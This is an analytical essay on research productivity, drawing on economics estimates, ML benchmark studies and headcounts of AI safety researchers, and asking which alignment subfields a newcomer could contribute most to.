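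The loss depends heavily on whether researchers can switch problems. When they stay on one problem for good, the best allocation is at most about 20% better than the competitive one in the paper's calculation. When they can switch after each discovery, at a cost, competitive research achieves only 28% of the attainable value, according to a rough calculation based on estimated patent values. This share falls to 17% as switching becomes almost free, because even more researchers rush to the best problems.

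These percentages shouldn't be applied to alignment. In the model, the winner takes everything, but a second team that reaches the same alignment result at least checks it. The model also assumes that new problems arrive regardless of which ones have been solved. If solving good problems tends to raise other good ones, as Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge it may, less is lost by solving them early.

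The direction of the bias is easier to believe because it also appears in models with other incentives. In *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018), researchers who want to maximize their citations put too much effort into popular topics. The distortion is likely to be worse where people's talents are similar across topics, so a subfield whose newcomers all have similar training may be especially prone to it. An abstract by Bryan and Lemus, reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), describes firms racing towards easy projects while capturing only part of the value of their inventions. They conclude that patents and prizes can leave society worse off than no policy, because a good policy would have to account for inventions that nobody ends up making.

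### Working now or later

An entrant has some choice about when to work as well as where, and the literature on existential risk (risks of human extinction or similarly permanent catastrophe) contains an argument for waiting. In 2014, Ord compared the value of an hour of labour at different dates. He argued that because we can't see far into the future, early research may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach to the right one. Other people might have done the research anyway, or tools built later might have made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

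Ord still saw reasons to do some work early. Early labour is especially useful for changing a movement's direction, improving skills and organisations, and recruiting people. An hour spent on recruitment early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each step finished before the next can start. Ord was least sure about this reason, because it wasn't clear how many years ahead such work had to begin.

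Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that we should prefer earlier work, all else being equal, because we don't know when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on the problem in future. If the risk comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each of them will have mattered more. Ord added this argument to the essay as a major reason for early research that the original had missed.

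Under logarithmic returns, a year of work is worth ten times as much when a subfield has ten researcher-years behind it as when it has a hundred. If better information and tools make later work ten times as useful, the two effects cancel. Working early is therefore better when a subfield is gaining people quickly but understanding slowly, unless a new tool is about to make work there much more useful, in which case it is better to wait.

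A researcher also gains less by waiting for a clearer view if less time remains before most of the risk from AI. Ord relied on a survey in which experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Ord's argument for waiting is also weaker for subfields such as emergent misalignment, where the failure already occurs in models that researchers can test.

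### When a subfield is too small

Even with diminishing returns, the first person in a new subfield may not be the most valuable, because a pioneer has to build up the knowledge from nothing, without mentors, and persuade funders to care about an unfamiliar problem. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) gives examples from animal welfare that almost nobody works on, such as the use of baitfish. In alignment, a pioneer may also struggle to find reviewers who can judge the work.

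In an interview quoted beneath that essay, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes the result as an S-curve, with returns that rise before they fall. He says that if nobody had discussed AI risk, people who suddenly became worried about it wouldn't know what to do.

Suppose the pool also requires a total of two researcher-years of set-up work on code, data and basic concepts before anyone can search it. A lone pioneer then has one year left and finds about 10 results. Two people sharing the set-up find 25, so the second adds about 15. The third adds 7.5. Returns therefore increase up to the second person and then fall, though more set-up work would make them increase for longer.

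Evidence on research groups supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used expert ratings from the UK's 2008 assessment of university research. Quality per head rose with group size up to a breakpoint, about 12.5 people in applied mathematics and 25 in physics, and then levelled off or rose more slowly. Kenna and Berche attribute this pattern to communication. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs who can help each other, until the group becomes too big for everyone to talk to everyone else.

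Below the breakpoint, a new member contributes their own work and also improves their colleagues' work. Kenna and Berche calculate that once a group is larger than half the breakpoint, a new member adds more to it than they would to a large group. They call this halfway point the critical mass, which is about six people in applied mathematics and 13 in physics.

Quality does not drop sharply below the critical mass. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, stress that small groups can do excellent work, and note that several analyses of citation counts found no sign of a critical mass. For computer science they found three candidate breakpoints in group size (11, 33 and 49), perhaps because the field combines very different kinds of research. Their groups also consist of colleagues at one university, whereas alignment researchers can get help from people elsewhere.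 Good groups also attract people, which would produce some of the correlation between size and quality even if size did not improve quality. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but think it isn't the main cause.

Increasing returns also create a coordination problem. *Concave and convex altruism* describes ten people choosing among ten identical projects, each of which needs many contributors to succeed. They would achieve far more by all picking the same project, but none can tell which to pick without knowing what the others will choose. A funder who can pay for several researchers at once doesn't have to wait for them to agree. In the pool with set-up costs, hiring two people to start a new subfield yields 25 results, while adding two to the ten in the original pool yields about 6.

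## Estimates of research productivity in industry and machine learning

Economists have estimated research productivity in several industries, and a few people have tried to do the same for machine learning. Each estimate requires measures of progress and of the effort behind it. Estimating φ, the effect of earlier results on later ones, from research productivity also requires an assumption about λ, the effect of adding researchers.

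### Chips, crops and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They measured progress as this steady growth of 35% a year. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so percentage growth per researcher fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

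They did the same for crops, measuring progress by growth in yields, and for listed firms, using sales growth among other measures. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and that research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

The 2017 working-paper version also reports how steeply research productivity falls as the technology itself improves. If we ignore duplication (λ = 1), subtracting that figure from 1 gives φ:

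| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | −6.2 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | −3.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | −1.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | 1.9 |
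| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet φ is much higher for chips. The 6.8% annual fall in chips is small relative to their 35% annual improvement, whereas the economy's research productivity fell by about 5% a year while its technology improved by only about 1.5%. Bloom and colleagues say productivity fell so steeply in chips because firms added researchers quickly, as demand for better chips made the extra research worth paying for. By this measure, chip researchers got a great deal of help from earlier work, even though chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find.

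Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less able recruits, who earn less. They point out that a lower λ would make the decline in research productivity smaller without reversing it. That is true for percentage growth, but a low enough λ could change the sign of φ. For the whole economy, φ would rise to zero if λ were about 0.16, meaning that doubling the number of researchers raised research output by only 12%. For corn, φ would stay negative at any positive λ, because the yearly gain in bushels shrank while seed research grew 23-fold.

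### The unit of progress

Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure but asks why it should be the benchmark.

For chips, whether research productivity rose or fell depends on the unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The number added each year rises by the same factor, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971. If we count doublings instead, each researcher in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much.

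The unit of output can also change the sign of φ, even when neither calculation contains a mistake. φ is 0.8 if output is measured in transistors. It must be negative if output is measured in doublings (again with λ at 1), because yearly output stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold and the stock of past doublings grew.

For someone choosing where to work, the most useful unit of research output is one that is always worth about the same. A thousand extra transistors greatly improved a chip in 1971 but would be trivial today, so doublings are closer to what users value. But a bushel of corn feeds as many people as it did in 1969, and the productivity of corn seed research, counted in bushels, fell about 30-fold over forty years. The decline in crops is therefore better evidence of fishing out than the more famous decline in chips, if the measures of yields and effort are sound.

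For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research output in years of life saved rather than percentage growth, because US life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure had fallen to just over one.

Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, it had been rising. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find before they get harder. Extrapolating from the first ten years of these data would have given the wrong direction for the next twenty, and few alignment subfields have even ten years of results.

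### Whose effort counts

Productivity estimates can depend heavily on what counts as research effort. For cotton, if only research on better seeds counts, effort rose more than tenfold and productivity fell. If research on pesticides and other crop protection also counts, effort rose only 1.7-fold and, with the same yields, productivity rose. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues couldn't get research spending by disease, so they measured effort by the number of papers. Productivity between 1975 and 2006 fell by a factor of 1.2 if all papers count and by a factor of 4.8 if only clinical trials do.

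For chips, the factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of each company's research is counted, and reaches 347 for Intel alone. The blog Nintil cites the Intel figure to raise the possibility that some companies are getting worse at finding ideas. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its own growth explains much of the 347-fold change. An estimate for alignment could be distorted in the same way if it covered only today's largest groups and started when they had a handful of staff.

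The choice of wage measure makes less difference. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) recalculated the results with two other wage measures in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. The yearly decline for chips became 5.6% or 5.8%, and φ stayed at 0.8. For agriculture as a whole, it mattered more whose research was included. With one of the new wage measures, φ was about −0.6 for US research and −1.7 for research worldwide, though the two estimates cover slightly different years.

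Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. But research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and may eventually lose its value.

A constant delay between effort and results doesn't affect the trend if effort grows at a steady rate, because last decade's effort then grew just as fast as this decade's. The delay matters when growth is uneven. If a subfield doubles its staff in January and projects take a year, output per researcher halves that year even though nobody has used up any ideas. Knowledge that loses its value causes a different error. If pests adapt to a pesticide, some of the next round of research only restores yields to their earlier level. Similarly, if researchers spend a year replacing a defence that attackers have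 broken, their work would look like a year without progress.

### Patents as a count of ideas

Yields and sales can stall for reasons unrelated to research. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated separately how research spending turns into ideas and how ideas turn into growth. They measured ideas by patents, which they matched to US private firms of every size, beginning in 1977.

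Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their 1977 level, but among listed firms they ended slightly below where they started. The firm data in the 2017 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper cover only listed firms, whose share of patents has fallen from 63% to 55%. Those data alone would show a decline that doesn't appear across all firms.

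More patents could mean more trivial ones, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, meaning those whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply around the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their 1977 level.

They then examined how a firm's patenting changes as it does more research. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it was associated with about 39% more. Returns within a firm still diminish steeply, though less than they used to. The relationship may not be causal, because a firm with promising ideas may both spend more and patent more.

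If firms were exhausting a common pool of ideas, patents should also fall across all firms after accounting for each firm's own research. Fort and colleagues found a significant long-run decline of this kind in only 2 of 18 versions of the estimate, but one of the two is the most conventional version, which relates patents granted to research spending. Part of that decline may offset the growing response of patents to spending in the same equation, since the terms have to add up to the patents that firms actually obtained. This version is weak evidence that ideas are running out, but it should count for more than one eighteenth of the total.

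What firms work on also changed greatly while patents per dollar rose. Manufacturers' share of these patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues observe that a new technology can bring a temporary burst of ideas, which levels off as the area matures. Their results are therefore evidence against a general shortage of ideas, but are compatible with individual areas running low.

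### One's own stock and everyone else's

Comparing countries gives a more direct estimate of φ, because some have accumulated many more patents than others. For 1973 to 1993, economists can relate the US patents granted to inventors in 16 other rich countries to each country's number of researchers and its earlier patents. They can adjust for lasting differences between countries, such as a greater tendency to patent, and for changes that affect every country in the same year.

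A country's yearly flow of new patents rises almost in proportion to its own stock of patents, which puts φ close to 1. But a larger stock in the rest of the world goes with fewer new patents. Foreign discoveries can help domestic inventors, but they also make new patents harder to get, because a patent has to be new to the whole world, and in these data the second effect is larger.

If every country's stock grows together, the two effects partly cancel, so φ for the world is lower than φ for a single country. Something similar may happen in an alignment subfield. An established group has its own code, datasets and experience, which can make its next result easier to produce. Other groups' publications also help it, but they leave fewer results for it to publish first. A newcomer has to meet the same standard without a stock of their own. Evidence that established groups are getting more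 productive therefore wouldn't show that the subfield has become easier to enter. Alignment researchers who publish their code and data reduce the newcomer's disadvantage, perhaps by a lot.

Klüppel and Knott found that US firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock is larger, but this finding may have the same limitation. They also found that research productivity kept falling from year to year after they accounted for knowledge and research staff. We would see such a fall across all firms if a common pool were running down while each firm's own knowledge still helped it.

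Klüppel and Knott conclude that fishing out can't explain the decline, because the highest research productivity achieved by any firm has been rising. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that easy results are running out for every firm, though the best firms might have moved to newer areas. The firm-level evidence strongly supports the claim that researchers build on earlier work, but gives weaker support to the claim that no area is being depleted.

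### From an idea to its use

If firms find as many ideas per dollar as they used to, something else must explain why growth hasn't risen with research spending. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds, which farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Farm yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would record a fall in research productivity. The article argues that roughly this has happened across the economy, because markets have become worse at letting innovative firms grow at the expense of less productive ones.

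In Fort and colleagues' results, an extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's patents was associated with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in the late 1970s, and 3.7 points more in 2012 to 2017. So firms seem to gain at least as much from their own ideas as before. Growth fell because of factors common to all firms, and Fort and colleagues suggest that one of these may be that firms now benefit less from *other* firms' ideas.

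The equivalent step in alignment is an AI laboratory's adoption of a published method. A laboratory that invents a training method can try it on its next model, but an outside group's method may go unused even if it works, because it slows the model down, needs data the laboratory doesn't have or was tested only on small models. Nobody appears to have measured how many published alignment methods laboratories adopt, or how long adoption takes.

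Suppose 40 researchers publish 20 useful methods a year and laboratories adopt four. A few years later, 80 researchers publish 40 a year, and laboratories still adopt four. Methods per researcher haven't changed, but adopted methods per researcher have halved. An economist would see falling research productivity when measuring progress by the behaviour of deployed models, but not when counting papers. Opening a new subfield would do little good. The remedy would be to make methods easier to adopt, and a newcomer who did this could have high counterfactual value even without discovering anything.

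Measurements can also understate research productivity. Laboratories don't publish everything they learn, so a count of public results could fall because they are publishing less, even if they are learning as much as before.

### Estimates for machine learning

Machine learning's public benchmarks make progress easier to record than in most fields. Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation applied the economists' equation to 93 of them and found research productivity falling by between 4% and 26% a year. Productivity would halve in about 17 years at the slower rate and in a little over two at the faster rate. Earlier progress made later progress easier (φ was positive), but crowding (a low λ) caused productivity to decline.

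That result is encouraging for newcomers to a field that uses a benchmark, provided they don't all do the same thing. But benchmarks may exaggerate the effect of crowding. When twenty teams work on a problem at once, only one can end the year with the best score, so the other nineteen can seem to have contributed nothing, even though some may have tested ideas that the next record-holder used or ruled out ideas that it avoided.

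Estimates for machine learning also need to account for computing power, because researchers have had far more of it each year. If an estimate leaves it out, some of computing power's contribution will look like help from earlier results. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates idea production functions for two well-established computer vision tasks, with separate measures of researchers' skills and the computing resources they used.

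An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose that over several years the number of researchers, the stock of accumulated results and the yearly output of new results all double, while computing power rises tenfold. If λ is 1 and computing power is ignored, φ is zero. But if the tenfold rise in computing power would have doubled output by itself, φ is −1. Someone who ignored computing power would conclude that fishing out and standing on shoulders were in balance, when better hardware had in fact made up for serious fishing out.

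A broad index of progress has the same problem. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined machine learning benchmarks into an index that has grown exponentially at a roughly constant rate over a long period. Publications and patents doubled about every ten years, and computing resources about every two. If we treat publications as effort, as Bloom and colleagues did for medicine, percentage growth per unit of effort halved every ten years. If we treat computing power as effort, it halved every two. Publications probably understate the growth in people, because the average AI paper has more co-authors than it used to, according to the forum post *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*

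### What records can show

Another approach is to look at successive record scores on benchmarks. Benchmarks have short histories, so Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* starts with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. In 25 speedrun categories, the improvements followed a power law, in which later records tended to bring smaller gains. A model based on this power law predicted new records better than the assumption that there would be none.

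Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, then applied the model to machine learning. Even the longest-running benchmarks had only about a dozen improvements, too few to show that their gains shrink in the same way. If they do, about one improvement in fifty should be ten times larger than recent ones. The accompanying paper, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), concluded that the benchmarks of the time were not yet saturated.

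Shrinking improvements wouldn't be enough to show fishing out anyway. The model relates the size of each improvement to the number of earlier records, but doesn't include the number of attempts between records. If players made a thousand attempts before the fifth record and ten before the sixth, the sixth could be a smaller improvement yet much easier to achieve. Each record also raises the standard for the next, as in Kortum's model. To estimate φ from records, we would need to know the effort behind both failed and successful attempts.

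### What an estimate would need in alignment

An estimate for an alignment subfield would first need a measure of progress that keeps the same meaning over time. Benchmarks often don't stay useful long enough to provide one. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation, that many others never came into wide use, and that gains could arrive in unforeseen bursts. An economist could splice several benchmarks together, but would have to decide how much progress on an older benchmark equals a given amount on a newer one, and the estimate of φ would depend on that decision.

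Estimates of research productivity depend on the scale used to measure progress, even within a single benchmark. Suppose the success rate of attacks on a model falls from 40% to 20% in the first year, to 10% in the second and to 5% in the third, while the number of researchers is 10, then 20, then 40. The average reduction per researcher is 2 percentage points in the first year and 0.125 in the third, a 16-fold fall. If each halving is equally valuable, output per researcher falls only fourfold. The better unit depends on how people use the model. If one successful attack is enough to cause a disaster and attackers can try as often as they like, even several halvings may be worth little.

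Models also change during the series, so a yearly score for the latest method on the latest model mixes improvements in methods with changes in the difficulty of the problem. One way to separate them is to test old and new methods on both old and new models. Methods have improved if the new method does better on the same old model, and the problem has become harder if the old method does worse on the new model.

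Data on research effort are scarcer. They would have to cover researchers' time, computing power and work done by AI agents, including effort on projects that failed and by groups that closed. Bloom and colleagues included chip makers that are no longer household names, because omitting them would have understated early effort and overstated the decline in productivity. Counts of published papers can't replace effort data if AI tools have made papers quicker to write, since each paper would then represent less work. Laboratories could supply much better figures, though they may not want rivals to see them.

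Finally, the series has to be long and uneven enough to separate φ from λ. If researchers and results both grow at a steady rate, even twenty more years of data wouldn't help. An abrupt cut in funding would help, because the number of researchers would fall but the stock of results would not.

Economists usually get around this by comparing many firms or countries, and an alignment researcher could compare subfields. Controlling for changes that affect every subfield in the same year would remove much of the effect of better AI models, but it would also hide the depletion of any ideas the subfields share. A subfield that is promising for unrelated reasons may also have both a large stock of results and a high rate of new ones, which would make the estimate of φ too high.

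Recording effort monthly instead of yearly wouldn't make up for a short history, because φ has an effect only as the stock of results changes. When the stock has grown by 10%, a subfield with φ at 0.5 is only about 15% faster than one with φ at −1, a gap that a single lucky project could produce. By the time the stock has quadrupled, the first subfield is eight times as fast as the second.

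## Counts of researchers and papers, and researchers' own judgements

Most public data on the effort behind alignment research are headcounts. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimates that technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment, since it also includes work such as protecting AI systems from attackers.

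### How many researchers

McAleese listed 70 organisations and guessed the size of each after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The estimates for the organisations still active total 604 people. Of these, 122 work on interpretability, 100 on evaluations (tests of what models can and tend to do), 82 on the safety of language models, and 8 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents and their goals. Another 190 are in a miscellaneous category that includes adversarial robustness.

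The list puts each organisation in only one category, so it doesn't show how many people study robustness, and it counts all 40 people credited to Anthropic as interpretability researchers even though the company also has an alignment team. Much of interpretability is new, since 57 of the 122 interpretability researchers on the list work at organisations founded in 2024.

The doubling since 2022 is uncertain because the 2022 and 2025 headcounts come from different lists. The 2025 list uses each organisation's present size for every year. By that count, the organisations that existed in 2022 already had 386 people, so the field has grown by 56% since then. Most of those organisations were probably smaller in 2022, so the true growth may be between 56% and 100%.

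The same assumption gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. It puts the whole field at about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was around then remembers at most 30. If we overstate early effort, we understate how fast effort has grown, and any fall in results per researcher will look smaller than it was.

Changes in who is counted can affect the totals as much as growth does. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) counted 5 of the 21 research fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, because many also worked elsewhere. The 2025 list of non-technical organisations gives 25 for the centre. Someone who works there replied to McAleese that perhaps a quarter of those 25 do relevant work, which would leave about six. Most of the apparent fivefold growth would then come from a change in who is counted.

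McAleese's count of 604 is probably too low. McAleese agrees that it covers people at AI safety organisations and misses, for example, a university language-model researcher who spends half the week on alignment. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current figure might be 50–100% too low, which would put the total at roughly 900 to 1,200. By one estimate, more than 500 people at AI companies adjust models' behaviour after their initial training, nearly as many as on McAleese's list. Counting them as alignment researchers could nearly halve any estimate of results per researcher.

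Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. In the March newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That estimate is of the same order of magnitude as McAleese's figure, but it is too rough to show whether the field grew over the year.

Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 trainees to finish in 2026, three to four times McAleese's headcount. If a quarter of them stayed in the field, the workforce would nearly double. Results per researcher might then fall in 2027 simply because about half the researchers were beginners.

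### How many papers

A yearly review of technical AI safety provides a detailed count of outputs, and a page called *Methodology* explains how its compilers made it. They collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025, kept about 800, and sorted them into roughly 70 research agendas. Some of the agendas were:

| Research agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
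| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 57 |
| Sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders | 44 |
| Reverse-engineering models | 33 |
| Control (getting useful work safely from a model that may be misaligned) | 22 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 |
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Debate (AI systems arguing opposite sides before a judge) | 6 |

The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its compilers say they "looked harder and the field has grown", and estimate the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 probably came from looking harder. The compilers also redefine the agendas every year, so the number of links for a single agenda can't simply be compared across years.

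Dividing these counts by the headcounts doesn't measure research productivity. The review lists about 200 outputs across all of interpretability, or 1.7 for each of McAleese's 122 researchers, compared with 1.25 in agent foundations. But many of the interpretability papers come from academics whom McAleese didn't count, and the review lists several theoretical agendas close to agent foundations under other names. Papers also differ in effort, since one can take two weeks of work and another two years.

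Papers per researcher can rise while a subfield is running out of useful results. Suppose each early researcher spends a year on one paper worth ten units of progress. Five years later, the most valuable questions have been answered, but a newcomer can use the early researchers' code to apply the same method to other models and write four papers a year, each worth one unit. Papers per researcher have quadrupled, while progress per researcher has fallen by 60%.

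Co-authorship can mislead in a similar way. If four people who each wrote one paper a year start working together and produce six a year, each of them can list six papers a year instead of one, but their output per person has risen only from 1 to 1.5.

### Counting nouns instead

Lu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by counting nouns in computer science papers, since a noun counts once however many papers repeat it. A noun counts as a new idea in the first year it passes their test, which requires it to appear in ten papers in each of two successive years. It then stays in the active stock until it has failed the test three years in a row, and it can return later.

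The share of nouns that were new jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer in 2017, and declined after each jump. In AI, the second jump was larger than the first. Elsewhere in computer science, the share ended up below its pre-2012 level. Old nouns also fell out of use in waves, sometimes with a delay.

To measure exhaustion, Lu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the active stock in each period:

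active nouns in year t = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The stock starts near n₀ and levels off at a ceiling of n₀ + K. The number r sets how fast it rises, and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. After some year T, the curve is multiplied by e^(−d(t − T)), which makes the stock drop below the ceiling at a rate d. This fitted drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer.

That comparison rests on very few data points. The curve has six adjustable numbers (n₀, K, r, t₀, T and d), and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly counts, so the curve can pass close to almost any values they take. The later period adds only one or two counts. How far the stock fell short also depends on the ceiling, which is estimated from the same few points.

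They treat 2022 as the start of a language-model cycle, but their data are even thinner for the years since then. A noun has to appear again the following year, and the data end in 2025, so 2024 is the last year they can score. Deaths take longer to register, and a noun that dies in 2023 under their definition had already dropped below ten papers by 2022. So only the deaths recorded for 2024 could reflect a change in what researchers wrote about after 2022.

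The last year may also look worse than it was. Lu and colleagues used a December 2025 copy of OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. If it did not yet include all the papers from 2025, some nouns would have failed the test for 2024 only because of the missing papers. That would reduce births and increase deaths, and both would bend the curve downwards. A later copy of the catalogue would show whether this happened.

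New nouns are also an imperfect measure of new ideas. The name of a chatbot or a dataset can become a new noun without anyone having had a new idea, and a newly found effect can be named with existing words, as "emergent misalignment" was. Lu and colleagues got the same cycles when they counted noun phrases, which would catch that second case. Counting phrases doesn't help when a general method replaces many specialised ones, as the Transformer did in language processing, because the disappearance of the old terms would then be a sign of progress.

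The test's fixed threshold of ten papers works in their favour. A noun should pass it more easily as the field publishes more, so a stock that shrinks while the number of papers grows is harder to dismiss as an accident of counting.

### Does crowded attention exhaust ideas?

Lu and colleagues argue that crowding makes ideas fade, and they support this by measuring how concentrated researchers' attention is. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword gets the same number of papers and approaches 1 when a few keywords get nearly all of them. The coefficient rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same period.

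But the coefficient was flat until 2017, including the years after AlexNet. New ideas declined in those years too, so rising concentration can't explain that decline, at least by this measure. The data fit the weaker claim that concentration made the second decline steeper than the first. With only two declines to compare, many other differences between the periods could explain the steeper decline just as well.

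They found similar cycles in structural biology, after sharper electron microscopy in the 2010s and after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so the cycles are less likely to be peculiar to computer science or to company-led research. For biology, however, they counted only new and active nouns and didn't measure how concentrated attention was. AlphaFold also appears to have revived many dormant ideas by solving structures that had held up earlier work, so a noun falling out of use doesn't necessarily mean the idea is exhausted.

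They also simulated 100 scientists under a rule that people who submit more papers must review more. Accepted work clustered around the tastes of the most prolific authors. The simulation shows how a reviewing rule could narrow a field, but it assumes that reviewers dislike unfamiliar topics, and it doesn't test whether narrowing uses up ideas. A better test would compare fields that had similar breakthroughs but became crowded to different degrees afterwards.

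The study provides reasonable evidence that vocabulary booms and fades after a breakthrough, but only suggestive evidence that crowding is the cause. Its 184 topics include adversarial robustness and explainable AI but not alignment as a whole, so it can't show whether alignment subfields follow the same cycle.

### Large fields and long apprenticeships

Crowding can also make new results harder to notice. Lu and colleagues cite Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) as evidence that attention in growing fields concentrates on a set of established papers that become harder to displace. A newcomer's result may then be as good as an early one and still go unread. Someone who judged progress by which papers become well known would conclude that good ideas were running out.

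Most alignment subfields are probably too small for this to be a serious problem yet. One person can read the year's 44 listed papers on sparse coding, which would be impossible for a year of computer science. The effect may be stronger across alignment as a whole, where a funder has to choose among 70 agendas and may rely on the names they already know.

A field can also become harder to enter because there is more to learn first. Benjamin Jones's burden-of-knowledge model predicts larger teams in such fields, and the growing number of co-authors on AI papers fits that prediction. The analysis that found this growth covered 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent preprints, published between 1983 and 2023. The average number of references also grew, and both numbers rose fastest among the preprints.

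This pattern could arise because researchers have more to learn or because their habits have changed. A reader suggested that students now have to publish more and co-author papers to keep up, and that journals expect longer reference lists. The same reader expected the number of papers to have grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find if measured by papers per researcher. The analysis didn't cover whether newcomers publish their first paper later in life or specialise more, and either would be better evidence that researchers have more to learn.

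Alignment organisations report that junior applicants are plentiful but people who can lead research without supervision are scarce. This shortage may mean that the work now takes longer to learn, but rapid growth could also explain it. When a workforce doubles in three years, at least half of its members have less than three years' experience in the field, so mentors would be scarce even if the work were no harder to learn than before.

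### How a 2022 forecast turned out

Researchers may know things about their subfields that no count shows. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside rated twelve areas of AI safety for importance, neglectedness and tractability, with up to three dots for each. Their tractability ratings don't measure how many easy results are left. For example, they saw "an abundance of low-hanging fruit" in power-averseness, which means training AI systems not to gain more power than they need, because almost nobody had worked on it. But they gave it only two dots for tractability, since it relied on a less developed kind of machine learning.

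We can compare four of their ratings with the review's list for 2025:

| Area | Tractability in 2022 | Their comment | Closest work listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 2 of 3 | Many easy results | No agenda of its own |
| Trojans (hidden misbehaviour set off by a secret signal) | 2 of 3 | Many easy results | 3 outputs on poisoned training data |
| Honest AI | 2 of 3 | Early stages | About 20 outputs on detecting lies and hidden knowledge |
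| Transparency (roughly interpretability) | 1 of 3 | No solid line of attack so far | About 180 other interpretability outputs |

Researchers did the most work in the area with the lowest rating and apparently very little in the two areas with many easy results. However, the review may have missed work on Trojans by security researchers who don't describe it as AI safety.

These counts measure activity, so they don't prove the ratings wrong. The 180 interpretability papers may not have produced the solid line of attack that Hendrycks and Woodside thought the area lacked, and Google DeepMind's team has since given up ambitious reverse-engineering. In power-averseness, the easy results may still be there, or people may have tried and found them harder than they looked. Either way, the prospect of easy results wasn't enough to attract researchers. The raters also had an interest in power-averseness,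 because they were developing penalties for power-seeking themselves.

### Do researchers choose problems because they are easy?

If selection causes crowding, as the critical essay from 2024 argues, we would expect a different pattern, in which people gather wherever results come easily. In the essay's example, a newcomer named Alice works on extracting a model's knowledge even when its answers are misleading. After a few months she rightly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she leaves for governance work. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding, though nobody can easily measure whether his results make AI safer. Over time, the field fills up with people like Bob.

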